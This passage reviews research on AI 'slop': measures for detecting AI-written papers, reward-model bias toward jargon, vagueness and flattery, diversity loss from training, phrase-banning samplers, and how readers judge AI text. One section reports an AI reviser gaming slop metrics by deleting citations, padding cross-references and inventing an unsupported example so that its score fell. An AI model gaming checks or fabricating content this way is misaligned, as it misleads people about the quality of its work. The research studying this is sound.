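Oh and colleagues tried to build measures of quality for scientific papers, but they tested them mainly on authorship. Most of the six measures follow fixed counting rules. For example, a sentence counts as recycled if it has at least eight words and at least half of them belong to eight-word runs that appeared in an earlier section. A citation counts as isolated if its sentence doesn't group the cited work with another work or relate the two.

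The most elaborate measure concerns the order of an argument. One language model picks out the main claims in the introduction. A second calculates how much each other sentence s helps to predict a claim c:

support(s, c) = average over the words of c of [log p(word | s and the earlier words of c) − log p(word | the earlier words of c)]

If the sentence that gives a claim the most support comes after it, the measure counts the claim as unsupported when the reader reaches it.

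The next table shows how often the AI-generated paper in a pair scored worse on each measure. The last column shows how many AI-generated papers each measure would catch at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones.

| Measure | Correct pairs | AI papers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Items that no other section refers to | 90.5% | 65% |
| Unneeded detail in method diagrams | 80.9% | 36% |
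| Isolated citations | 79.3% | 44% |
| No concrete example | 76.4% | 0% |
| Recycled sentences | 72.3% | 47% |
| Claims before their grounds | 58.6% | 16% |
| All six combined | 85.9% | 27% |
| Binoculars, a token-based detector | 68.7% | 24% |

The measure of missing cross-references did better alone than all six measures combined. The combined score works well for choosing between two papers, but a journal would need to assess papers one at a time, and used that way the score catches only about a quarter of AI-generated papers.

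### Slop or signs of authorship

The correct answer in each pair is the machine-written paper, so a measure can succeed by detecting any habit of the systems involved, harmless or not. Two features of the comparison may also exaggerate the results. In 247 pairs, an accepted human-written paper was compared with a submission to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for AI-authored research that rejected 199 of those submissions. And for 229 of the AI-generated papers, Oh and colleagues had to reconstruct the structure from a PDF, whereas they read the human-written papers from their source files. Any cross-reference lost in reconstruction would count against the AI-generated paper. A check on 18 papers available in both formats found a median of 20 headings in the reconstructions and 21 in the source files, which suggests that few headings were lost but doesn't show whether cross-references were.

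The comparison among human-written ICLR papers avoids both problems. Oh and colleagues converted each paper's score into an estimated probability of AI authorship, which was 26% for papers that reviewers rated 2 and 12% for papers rated 9. Papers with more slop also got lower marks for soundness and contribution, as well as presentation. The ordinary detectors mostly did worse than chance at separating rejected papers from accepted ones, so they tended to rate accepted papers as more AI-like.

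The measures therefore reflect more than authorship. But authors who connect their sections may also run better experiments, so we can't conclude from the ratings that adding a cross-reference improves a paper. Comparing the 48 accepted Agents4Science papers with the 199 rejected ones would test quality more directly, because AI systems were the main authors in both groups.

### Lowering the score without repairing the paper

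Oh and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, revise every AI-generated paper over three rounds. In some conditions, the model got only general instructions, such as improving the paper's clarity and argument. In the "slop-aware" condition, it got a list of detected slop patterns, with their locations and advice on fixing them. It was not given the scoring formulas or a target score, and it was told not to invent anything.

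SciSlopHarness, the paper's own method, also listed the patterns and their locations, but added a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, as a reviewer. The reviewer compared each change with the original manuscript, the experiment's output files and the code, and reversed any change that these records didn't support.

Oh and colleagues measured success by how far the revised papers' average scores were from those of the human-written papers. A positive distance means more slop than in the human-written papers, and a negative distance means less. The total is the sum of the distances on all six measures, ignoring their signs.

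| Revision | Recycled sentences | Unreferenced items | Isolated citations | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.399 | +0.201 | +0.289 | 1.780 |
| General instructions (Claude Code) | +0.191 | +0.180 | +0.188 | 1.395 |
| Slop-aware | −0.400 | −0.660 | −0.411 | 2.307 |
| SciSlopHarness | +0.100 | +0.078 | +0.085 | 0.519 |

Slop-aware revision lowered all three scores far below the human average, but often with poor edits. To fix one repetitive sentence, the model rewrote it without its four citations. Another paper had a table that no other section mentioned, so the model filled the conclusion with references to three sections, three tables and two figures. When a third paper lacked a concrete example, the model made up a physics question about a falling rubber ball, with answers that appear nowhere in the project's records. The paper's score for that flaw fell from 1 to 0.

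SciSlopHarness kept the four citations. In the second paper, it added one reference, where the table supported a claim, and explained what the table showed. In the third, the editing model again inserted an example that the records didn't support. The reviewer removed it, and the final version states that the paper shows no individual cases.

The total distance treats the human average as ideal, so it penalises a paper for having fewer recycled sentences than people write. If we count only slop above the human average, slop-aware revision scores better than Claude Code (0.837 against 1.395), and SciSlopHarness is still the best at 0.519. However, SciSlopHarness had advantages that the other methods lacked, including a tool for editing images and half credit for admitting that a paper has no example. Its distance is 53% smaller than Claude Code's on the three measures in the table, compared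 with the published 63% on all six. SciSlopHarness still looks better, but the evidence is limited to scores, automatic checks and selected examples, with no ratings from readers of the revised papers.

### When a measure becomes a target

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. In ordinary papers, a reference to a table usually means that the author needed the table to support a point, so the number of references partly reflects the reasoning. An editor told about four unreferenced tables can work out which arguments depend on them, or can write one sentence that mentions all four. Both edits lower the score equally, but the second takes much less work.

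Oh and colleagues found the same trade-off when they removed parts of their method. Without the reviewer, the revised papers came closer to the human averages, at a distance of 0.11 compared with 0.17 for the full method (on a different scale from the table). But in 23% of rounds the revisions broke a basic safeguard, such as the requirement to keep every cited work and reported number. The full method had no such failures, yet choosing by distance alone would have favored the version without the reviewer.

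An AI judge's scores can become a target in the same way. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compares an AI judge's scores for patent drafts with those of a patent attorney. The overall correlation was fairly high, at 0.717, and it was strongest for the quality of the figures. For the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects, the correlation was only 0.103. A drafting tool tuned to raise this judge's scores could easily improve the drawings without strengthening the claims.

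## Experiments on why language models write this way

If a reward model gives vague answers higher scores, preference training could teach a language model to write them. Experiments show fairly clearly that reward models score some bad habits more highly, and that the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot usually makes its writing less varied. The evidence that models pad their answers when they are unsure is only correlational. Several methods can remove stock phrases, but the resulting stories can still lack substance.

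### Extra credit for jargon and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests which features of an answer a reward model responds to by comparing pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. Ordinary answers can't show this because length, lists and technical terms tend to occur together, and a long answer may be better because it contains more information. To make each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Both answers in the pair are rewrites, so accidental changes from rewriting should affect both. In the example for jargon, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

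The experiment covered length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Four reward models scored the answers, and three people judged each pair. The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Some of this conflict may come from the scoring. People could call a pair a tie, which counted as not preferring the exaggerated version, while a reward model almost always scores one answer higher. A pair that people found equally good could therefore count as a conflict if the model scored the exaggerated version higher.

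People and reward models agreed much more closely about lists. Reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. Bullet points in chatbot answers may therefore reflect what people want, at least when they compare two short answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used language models as judges of flattery. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

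The bias probably comes in part from the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one answer had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons in which a jargon-filled or vague answer lost, then trained the models further. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by about four or five points for lists and flattery, which the models hadn't been overrating before the extra training.

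These experiments show that changing one feature of an answer changes the score a reward model gives it, and that changing the reward model's training examples changes which features score well. But Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the corrected reward models without using them to train a language model, so they didn't show how much of a chatbot's padding would disappear.

### A taste for the familiar

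Raters may also prefer whatever sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it narrows what a model writes even if the reward model copies the raters perfectly. They write the reward for an answer y to a request x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p₀(y | x) + noise

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and p₀ is the probability that the base model, the one before preference training, would write it. If α is positive, raters give extra credit to answers that the base model already found likely. If β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the base model, the best solution for preference training is

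p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^γ × e^(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters. Suppose a model can tell nine equally funny jokes about coffee, and the base model tells one of them 20% of the time and each of the others 10%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, γ is 3. The favourite goes from twice as likely as each of the other jokes to eight times as likely, so the model tells it half the time. With β = 0.1, γ is 6 and the model tells it 89% of the time. This happens even if no rater dislikes the other eight jokes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help.

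Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether α is positive using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Answers to which a base model assigned a higher probability got higher ratings for helpfulness, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models. This supports the idea that raters prefer conventional text, but equally correct answers can still differ in other ways. Conventional text may also be clearer or better organised, and raters would be right to reward that. The researchers derived the link between this preference and repetitive output but did not test it. A direct test would compare the writing of a model trained on ratings with the bias and one trained on ratings without it.

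The proposed remedy is to ask the model for five answers instead of one, along with the probability of each. This table gives the average diversity of the results on a scale from 0 (identical meanings) to 100.

| | One answer at a time | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

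Most of the improvement came from asking for several answers at once. Also asking for probabilities helped further here, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that this works about as well as a plain request for many answers, or worse. When GPT-4o gave as many as 100 answers to simple questions, its coverage score was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities.

### Fewer ways to continue

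Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing directly from the model's probabilities. At each step they calculated the entropy, −Σ p log p, over the tokens the model might plausibly choose. If H is the average entropy per token, then

branching factor = e^H

A model that always has four equally likely next tokens has a branching factor of 4. If one token has a probability of 95% and another has 5%, the branching factor is about 1.2.

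The chatbots' branching factor was usually two to five times lower than that of the base models they were made from, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. A chatbot often has only one likely way to begin, which would help explain why so many answers open with the same few words.

Preference training is only part of the reason. Developers usually do supervised fine-tuning first, which trains the model to imitate example answers. For two versions of OLMo 2, an open model with published intermediate stages, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor for stories by 42.3% in the smaller model and 14.9% in the larger one. Preference training reduced it by 20.5% and 25.6%, respectively. In a third model, supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference training then lowered it to 2.17. Supervised fine-tuning uses no ratings, so raters' taste for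 familiar text can't directly explain the reductions it caused.

Comparing a model before and after a stage of training gives good evidence that the stage caused any change, but each stage uses many examples, and it is less clear which ones matter. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that supervised fine-tuning can make a model's answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. In one case, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno identified 3,053 stories in an open model's later training data as the likely source of a recurring story about a man called Elias and a lighthouse.

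A few conventional words may be enough to narrow the range of what a model writes next. Yang and colleagues had a base model write answers, but let a smaller chatbot supply a word whenever the base model gave no next word a high probability. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the base model's branching factor fell soon afterwards. They take this as a sign that chatbot training mostly steers models towards patterns they had already learned from human text.

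Less variety is useful when a question has one right answer. On science and mathematics questions, the base version of Llama 3 70B lost 18.6% of its score when Yang and colleagues loosened the settings for choosing tokens, but the chatbot version lost only 3.3%. Less variety is a disadvantage for a parent who asks for a new bedtime story every night.

### Padding an uncertain answer

Some padding may be unrelated to a preference for long answers. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 language models questions with correct answers of no more than three words and told the models to be as concise as possible. They counted any answer longer than three tokens as verbose. When asked for the size of a dataset, one model replied "It is very large", but the correct answer was 3,029. GPT-4o gave verbose answers to half of the questions about books and film scripts.

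The verbose answers were usually worse. Averaged over all models and question sets, they contained 12 percentage points less of the correct answer's wording, even though longer answers had more room for it. The models Zhang, Das and Zhang examined were also less certain when they gave verbose answers. The researchers' explanation is that when no informative word stands out as a likely continuation, the model starts with something safe, such as part of the question, and then has to finish the sentence.

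This is plausible, but hard questions could separately cause both uncertainty and longer answers. Zhang, Das and Zhang didn't test whether giving a model the missing fact would stop the padding. They did try passing each verbose answer to a stronger model. For the small model Mistral 7B, this cut the share of verbose answers from 64% to 17% on questions about research papers, but replacing an answer doesn't show why the first model padded it.

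The models are also old. Newer models mostly kept to the length limits in SlopBench, but its tasks didn't test their knowledge.

### Banning a phrase

Whatever causes an overused phrase, we can try to forbid it. The difficulty is that a model writes in tokens. If "catatonic" consists of "cat" and "atonic", a ban on its first token also blocks every other word that begins with that token. The sampler that Paech and colleagues built waits until a banned phrase is complete, goes back to its first token, lowers that token's probability and chooses again:

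new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

The strength s runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which is effectively a complete ban. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, s is 0.2 and someone asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The word's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next candidate, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005, about 5% as high. The sampler keeps only tokens with at least 10% of the probability of the most likely token, so it excludes "mural" and still picks "tapestry", which is appropriate for this essay.

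Going back to replace phrases slowed text generation by 69% with 1,000 phrases on the list and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues therefore also trained the model itself to avoid the phrases. Each training example stops just before a banned phrase would begin, for instance after "Once upon a time, Princess". Training then makes "Elara" less likely as the next word and alternatives such as "Nadia" and "Freya" more likely. This adjustment stops once the alternatives are sufficiently more likely than "Elara", and the training penalises changes to the likelihood of unrelated tokens.

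In Gemma 3 12B, this method removed 83% to 92% of the listed phrases, while the writing-quality score stayed within about a point of the original 67.8. When Paech and colleagues turned off its stopping rule, it removed 98% of the phrases, but the writing-quality score fell to 19.6.

There is strong evidence that these methods suppress phrases, but weaker evidence that they improve the writing, because GPT-5 gave the scores and AI ratings of prose often differ from readers' ratings. The methods also can't repair a bad argument or add a missing fact, because they only choose between ways of continuing the same text.

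### New favourites

Removing one favourite can create another. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages and compared ways to stop them from reusing characters' names. For each set of stories they calculated the probability that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where cᵢ is the number of characters with name i and N is the number of characters. If ten characters include four called Elara and six with different names, the result is 12/90, or about 13%. They then divided the total into repeats of each model's original favourites and repeats of other names. The table shows averages for 19 of the models.

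| Method | Original favourites | Other names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| Ban on the model's 20 most frequent names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| AI reviewer that checks how often a name has occurred | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Choice among proposed names, with a strict limit on repeats | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

With the ban, Gemma 3 27B's most common name changed from Tiber to Hemlock, and Qwen 3.6 35B's changed from Elara to Zog. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect. But the new names were less dominant than the old ones, and total repetition still fell by more than three-quarters. The names also became stranger. In English, the share that appear in official records of first names fell from 52% to 20%. Llama 3.3 70B, which is missing from the table, seldom named its characters until it received a list of names to avoid, after which it called 78 of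 them Zorvath.

A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Repetition rose in 13 of the 20 models, by an average of 1.1 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 2.6, so the rise could be due to chance. In a smaller test on the opening words of sentences, an anti-cliché instruction raised one measure of repetition from 32.5% to 53.8%. The instruction may prime the model to produce clichés, but the evidence for this is thin.

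In the most successful method, the model writes the story with placeholders for names, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities. Software chooses a set whose names haven't come up often. The method uses about 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Having the model propose sets of names removed 89% of the repetition even when the software didn't penalize repeats.

Three readers, including one of the researchers, then compared some of the stories without knowing which method had produced them. They found the strict method's names more natural in six of the eight pairs where a majority had a preference, but the original stories more creative in seven of ten. Both results could easily be due to chance. A publisher could use the method to avoid having too many characters named Elara across its stories, but this comparison doesn't show that readers would like each story more.

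### Learning from professional writers

In ordinary preference data, both answers may be bad, and choosing the less bad one doesn't teach the model much. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, 18 professional writers instead corrected 1,057 AI-written paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction. They made 8,035 edits and sorted them into seven categories, including purple prose and poor sentence structure. Paragraphs from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good and had many of the same faults.

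*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) trained a reward model on an enlarged set of these edits. The model learned to identify which of two paragraphs had been edited and to predict the score from 1 to 10 that the writers had given each paragraph. On 4,729 comparisons of writing quality, it chose the better text 74.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3, the best general language model tested.

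Part of that result comes from recognising AI text. In one of the five sets of comparisons, every pair had one human-written text and one AI-written text, and an AI-text detector got all of them right. The reward model's average accuracy on the other four sets is 67.9%. It matched the votes of ordinary users on a chatbot comparison site only 51% of the time. Those votes may be noisy, since no system did well on them, but professional writers and casual users may also want different things. If so, a model trained on casual users' votes won't necessarily write in a way that professionals admire.

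To test whether the reward model was useful, Chakrabarty and colleagues took 100 AI drafts and had a language model write 20 edited versions of each. Nine professional writers then ranked the original draft, a random edited version and the version the reward model scored highest. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. A random edit was only slightly better than no edit, so much of the benefit came from choosing well among the 20 versions. This is better evidence than an AI judge's score, because the writers hadn't seen the reward model's scores.

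### Something to write about

Some edits add information as well as improve the style. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* illustrates its method with a paragraph about a father and daughter who eat at a Japanese restaurant. In the model's draft, "the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks", and the chef acknowledges the pair's "consistency without words". The edited version adds that they have been coming for two years, since the mother died. That detail explains why the dinners matter, and the model couldn't have added it by deleting clichés.

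Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the role of content separately by giving several language models short and detailed instructions for the same 50 paragraphs. The short instructions were about 30 words long, and the detailed ones were 150 to 200 words long, with much more about what happens. A retrained version of their reward model scored the results. With short instructions, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 out of 10. With detailed ones, the newest models tested, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 7.0. Creative-writing students who worked from the same details had a median of 8.6.

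The students' lead is weak evidence by itself, because retraining had taught the reward model to score paragraphs by published students highly and those by award-winning authors even higher. The improvement from short to detailed instructions is more informative, although readers would still have to confirm it. It suggests that part of what looks like bad style is a lack of material. However, the detailed instructions were often half to three-quarters as long as the paragraph requested, so whoever wrote them had already done much of the work of composing it.

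## Experiments on readers

Researchers have run experiments on readers that change either the text or what people believe about its author. When nobody mentions AI, readers often find AI-assisted writing clearer than human writing and trust its author more, but they usually trust the author of the same text less if they learn that AI was involved. Few of these experiments used texts that anyone had independently rated as slop, so the evidence is mostly about AI-written text in general.

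### Who recognises AI writing

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested readers on the collection of articles that Shaib and colleagues later drew on. In each of five rounds, readers labelled 60 articles, half of them AI-written. In the first round, four people who didn't use language models for writing labelled 57% of the AI-written articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human-written ones. Their performance was close to chance, though their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5.

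One of the first five participants in a study by Russell and colleagues edited AI-written text every day and was almost always right. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience. In the first round, the five experienced participants caught 93% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once.

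Individual readers were less reliable than the majority vote. One caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none of those it was instructed to make sound human. Another flagged 30% of the human-written articles as AI-generated in the round that used Claude. A magazine that relies on one experienced editor can therefore expect more mistakes than the majority vote made. The study had only nine readers, and the models date from 2024.

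The inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and expected people to write more grammatically than models. The experienced readers knew that models overuse certain words, such as "testament" and "crucial", and that people make more grammatical mistakes. They also noticed that human journalists keep writing "says" while models switch to "notes" and "explains". Some of their clues, such as vague, optimistic endings, are also faults in Shaib and colleagues' taxonomy, but others, such as writing "notes" instead of "says", don't make the text worse for the reader.

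Knowing a subject doesn't seem to be enough to recognise AI-written text about it. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with a background in machine learning read research abstracts in three versions: the original, written before ChatGPT, one edited by Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model, and one that Llama wrote from the rest of the paper. The 33 participants who had to guess the source were right in 35 of 98 cases, or 36%, where chance would give 33%. They suspected some AI involvement in 18 of the 32 human-written abstracts, but in only 13 of the 33 that were entirely AI-written.

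All of these participants had used language models, though not necessarily for daily editing. Abstracts are also short and formulaic whoever writes them, so they offer fewer clues than news articles. Most other studies also found that ordinary readers are bad at recognizing AI text. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) found that more than 1,000 participants were poor at telling bots' posts from people's. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), the judges' choice of the more "human" document didn't depend on whether its writer had used AI.

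### Accusing the wrong people

Outside experiments, readers who suspect AI often say so in public. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (Miklian and Katsos, 2026) analysed 25 million comments posted on Hacker News and Reddit between 2023 and 2026. The share of AI accusations that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites, with no such rise in older terms for fake posts, such as "shill" and "astroturf". "Slop" now accounts for 94% of the insulting labels.

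Miklian and Katsos also compared comments that drew an accusation with similar comments that didn't. The features that statistically separate AI-written from human-written text did not predict which human-written comments people accused of being AI-written. They conclude that accusations increasingly serve as social gatekeeping, policing who belongs in a discussion, rather than as a filter for AI.

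The shift in the accusations from mockery to gatekeeping and protest supports this. The failed prediction is weaker support, because honest mistakes could produce it too. Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers had no community to defend, but were still confidently wrong because they relied on the wrong clues. Accusers may also react to things outside the prose, such as a new account or a suspiciously quick reply.

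Readers sometimes call a text "AI-generated" to say that it is bad. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) found customer reviews that made this accusation against two books that cannot contain text from a language model. The reviewers were really complaining that the writing was generic or repetitive. An accusation of slop is therefore decent evidence that a reader disliked or distrusted a text, but it doesn't reliably show who wrote it.

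### Readable text and confidence

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, gave 297 people with computer-science backgrounds three abstracts each to edit. Some got the original abstracts of published papers, and others got versions GPT-4o had written from the papers' contents. Participants could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted their edited version.

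Participants who didn't know the source rated the AI-written abstracts more readable than the originals (73.0 compared with 67.9 out of 100). They also changed about 63 fewer characters on average when editing the AI abstracts, and were more confident in the result, by 2.34 points on a slider from 0 to 50. But reviewers accepted 70.6% of the edited AI abstracts and 73.0% of the edited originals, which is not a significant difference.

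Readability seems to explain part of this confidence. Each additional point of readability went with 0.22 more points of confidence, so a readability gap of about five points predicts a confidence gap of about 1.1. When Hazra and colleagues held readability constant, the difference in confidence fell from 2.34 to 1.25 and was no longer significant. About half of the difference remained, although they write that the direct effect of the AI source "largely disappears". In an analysis that also accounted for gender and education, the direct effect was 2.24 and significant.

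The same people rated readability and their own confidence, so anyone who simply liked an abstract could have rated both highly. To test whether smooth prose causes confidence, researchers would have to make an abstract smoother without changing what it reports.

Participants with bachelor's or master's degrees edited the AI-written abstracts less than the originals, whereas those with doctorates edited the AI-written ones more. The less experienced participants may have mistaken fluency for quality, as Hazra and colleagues suggest, but the study can't rule out that people with doctorates are less tolerant of prose that sounds machine-written.

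### Clearer prose and what readers learn

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) comes closer to changing only the style. GPT-3.5 rewrote passages from 2022 papers on language technology in response to requests that researchers actually make, such as "Please polish the following text". Twenty researchers in the field each compared 20 pairs of passages, and two people judged every pair.

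The table shows how strongly readers preferred the rewritten version. Cohen's d is the average preference divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Quality | Average preference for the rewrite (maximum 2) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Excitement | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 | 0.10 |

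The preference for clarity is fairly convincing, though the published statistics imply that Miletić and Falk treated all 400 judgments as independent. The judgments came from only 20 people, some of whom consistently favoured one kind of text on authenticity and trustworthiness, so the results are less certain than the calculation suggests. Miletić and Falk also chose pairs in which the two versions differed a lot and left out rewrites with obvious errors. Five participants they interviewed afterwards were generally negative about AI writing, although the group as a whole had preferred it.

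Readers found the rewrites clearer, which is a little surprising because the rewrites had longer words and a less varied vocabulary. Miletić and Falk found a similar change of style in 37,760 published papers. After ChatGPT's release, "utilize" became more common relative to "use", and "comprehensive" relative to "good". They also report that models often remove references when asked to improve a passage. A reader comparing two passages for smoothness has little reason to notice that a citation is gone.

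Miletić and Falk didn't test what their readers remembered, so their experiment doesn't show whether readers who found a passage clear also learned from it. Clarity could help or hinder learning, because clear sentences leave more attention for the ideas but can also make readers feel they have absorbed everything when they haven't. The rewrites also started from passages by researchers who had something to report, so a preference for them doesn't show that readers would enjoy or learn from fluent text that has no substance.

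### When readers don't know about the AI

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 adults in the UK rated their agreement with political proposals from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. A language model then wrote another paragraph from one of these three inputs, and participants could edit it until it reflected their view. They changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own.

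Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without hearing anything about AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative, 9.5 points clearer and 8.7 points more relevant. They also rated the writers of those paragraphs 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. The odds that readers placed a writer at a higher level of education were about five times as high for the AI-assisted paragraphs. The same people wrote both paragraphs being compared, so these impressions can't reflect real differences in education or conviction.

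The average change in impressions was 10.5 points when the model started from only a number, such as 70 out of 100, and 4.8 to 6.0 points when it reworked a full paragraph. Slop is supposed to be uninformative, but a model given only a number has to generate every reason itself, so the reader gets more arguments, though they aren't the writer's.

Röttger and colleagues also tested whether these impressions affect behaviour. They gave 802 new readers 20 pence per round and let them pass some of it to the writer of a paragraph, who would receive three times that amount and could decide how much to send back. Readers passed on 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In a separate experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted their opinions by 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale.

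Both effects were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions the most:

| How much AI had changed impressions | Extra money passed on | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 0.58 pence | Not significant |
| A lot | 2.49 pence | 2.87 points |

Röttger and colleagues suggest that the distortion itself causes the extra trust and persuasion. However, AI changed impressions most when the person's own paragraph was weak. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence with AI, while those who had already seemed confident gained 2.6. The pairs with the most distortion therefore probably include many of the worst human paragraphs, and readers may simply trust a competent paragraph more than a poor one.

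The unwelcome effects are hard to remove without losing the welcome ones. When Röttger and colleagues had software choose the draft closest to the writer's own position, the increase in apparent extremity fell from 7.4 to 3.4 points. But these drafts made writers seem less clear and confident than the usual AI drafts did, and writers preferred them to their own paragraphs 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%.

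### When readers do know

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, kept the texts the same and varied how much of each they attributed to AI. In Japan, 261 people each read four texts from a set of 18, which ranged from apology letters to an encyclopedia entry, and rated each text's supposed author. After each rating, the researchers told them that AI had written some percentage of the text, from 0 to 100, and they rated the author again. AI had actually written all of the texts, apart from small corrections.

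Readers rated the author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable as the stated percentage rose. The trust score is the sum of six items, each rated from −3 to 3. For descriptive texts such as the encyclopedia entry, the typical loss of trust seems to have been about 4.7 points, or roughly 0.8 per item. For personal letters and emails, the loss was another two points larger, or about 1.1 per item in total. People who knew more about AI were more forgiving.

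By Nakano and colleagues' estimates, AI use lowered perceived competence by 3.9 points in descriptive texts and by about two points in personal ones. They write that AI use "boosted perceived competence" in persuasive and personal writing, but their estimates for these texts are relative to descriptive ones.

The most common reason readers gave for lowering their ratings, in 144 comments, was doubt about the author's credibility or expertise. Another 103 comments objected to a lack of effort, mostly where the stated share of AI was at least half, and one reader doubted that an apology letter could be sincere if AI had helped even a little. In 132 comments, readers complained of mechanical or unnatural style. They had read the same sentences before the disclosure, so the label may have changed how the style seemed to them. In the other direction, one reader who was told that a report written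 by GPT-4o was entirely human-written called its author "very intelligent, capable, and sincere".

The design made the label hard to ignore, because the supposedly AI-written sentences were highlighted and readers had to explain any change in their ratings. Labels in ordinary life are easier to miss. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which an AI label on a short nutrition text made no meaningful difference to the text's ratings. Only about 42% of the people who read the labelled text reported that it had mentioned a source.

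### Changing the text and the label together

The same study can show a positive effect of the text and a negative effect of the label. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that readers often preferred AI-written short stories to human-written ones until they learned who had written them.

In Akpinar and colleagues' experiment with abstracts, half of the participants guessed the source and the other half were told it. The table gives their average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

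| Version | Source hidden | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, then AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Participants trusted the AI-edited abstracts least when the source was hidden and most when they knew it. When they chose a favourite from the three versions of each abstract, 55% picked the AI-edited one if the source was disclosed, but there was no clear favourite if it was hidden. So the preference for AI editing seems to come from the label "AI-edited" rather than from the prose.

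Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure itself builds trust, even in entirely AI-written abstracts. The table doesn't support this for those abstracts, because their average was barely different with disclosure than without it. Only the average with disclosure was significantly above zero, but that doesn't mean the two averages differ significantly.

In Nakano and colleagues' study, by contrast, disclosing partial AI use lowered trust, possibly because the two groups of readers started with different assumptions. The Japanese readers presumably believed that a person had written each text until they were told otherwise. The readers who had to guess the source of an abstract already suspected AI, and their comments suggest that they spent their time looking for signs of it, so learning that an abstract was "human-written, then AI-edited" may have been a relief. Akpinar and colleagues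 cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosure consistently reduced trust, so a gain in trust is probably the exception.

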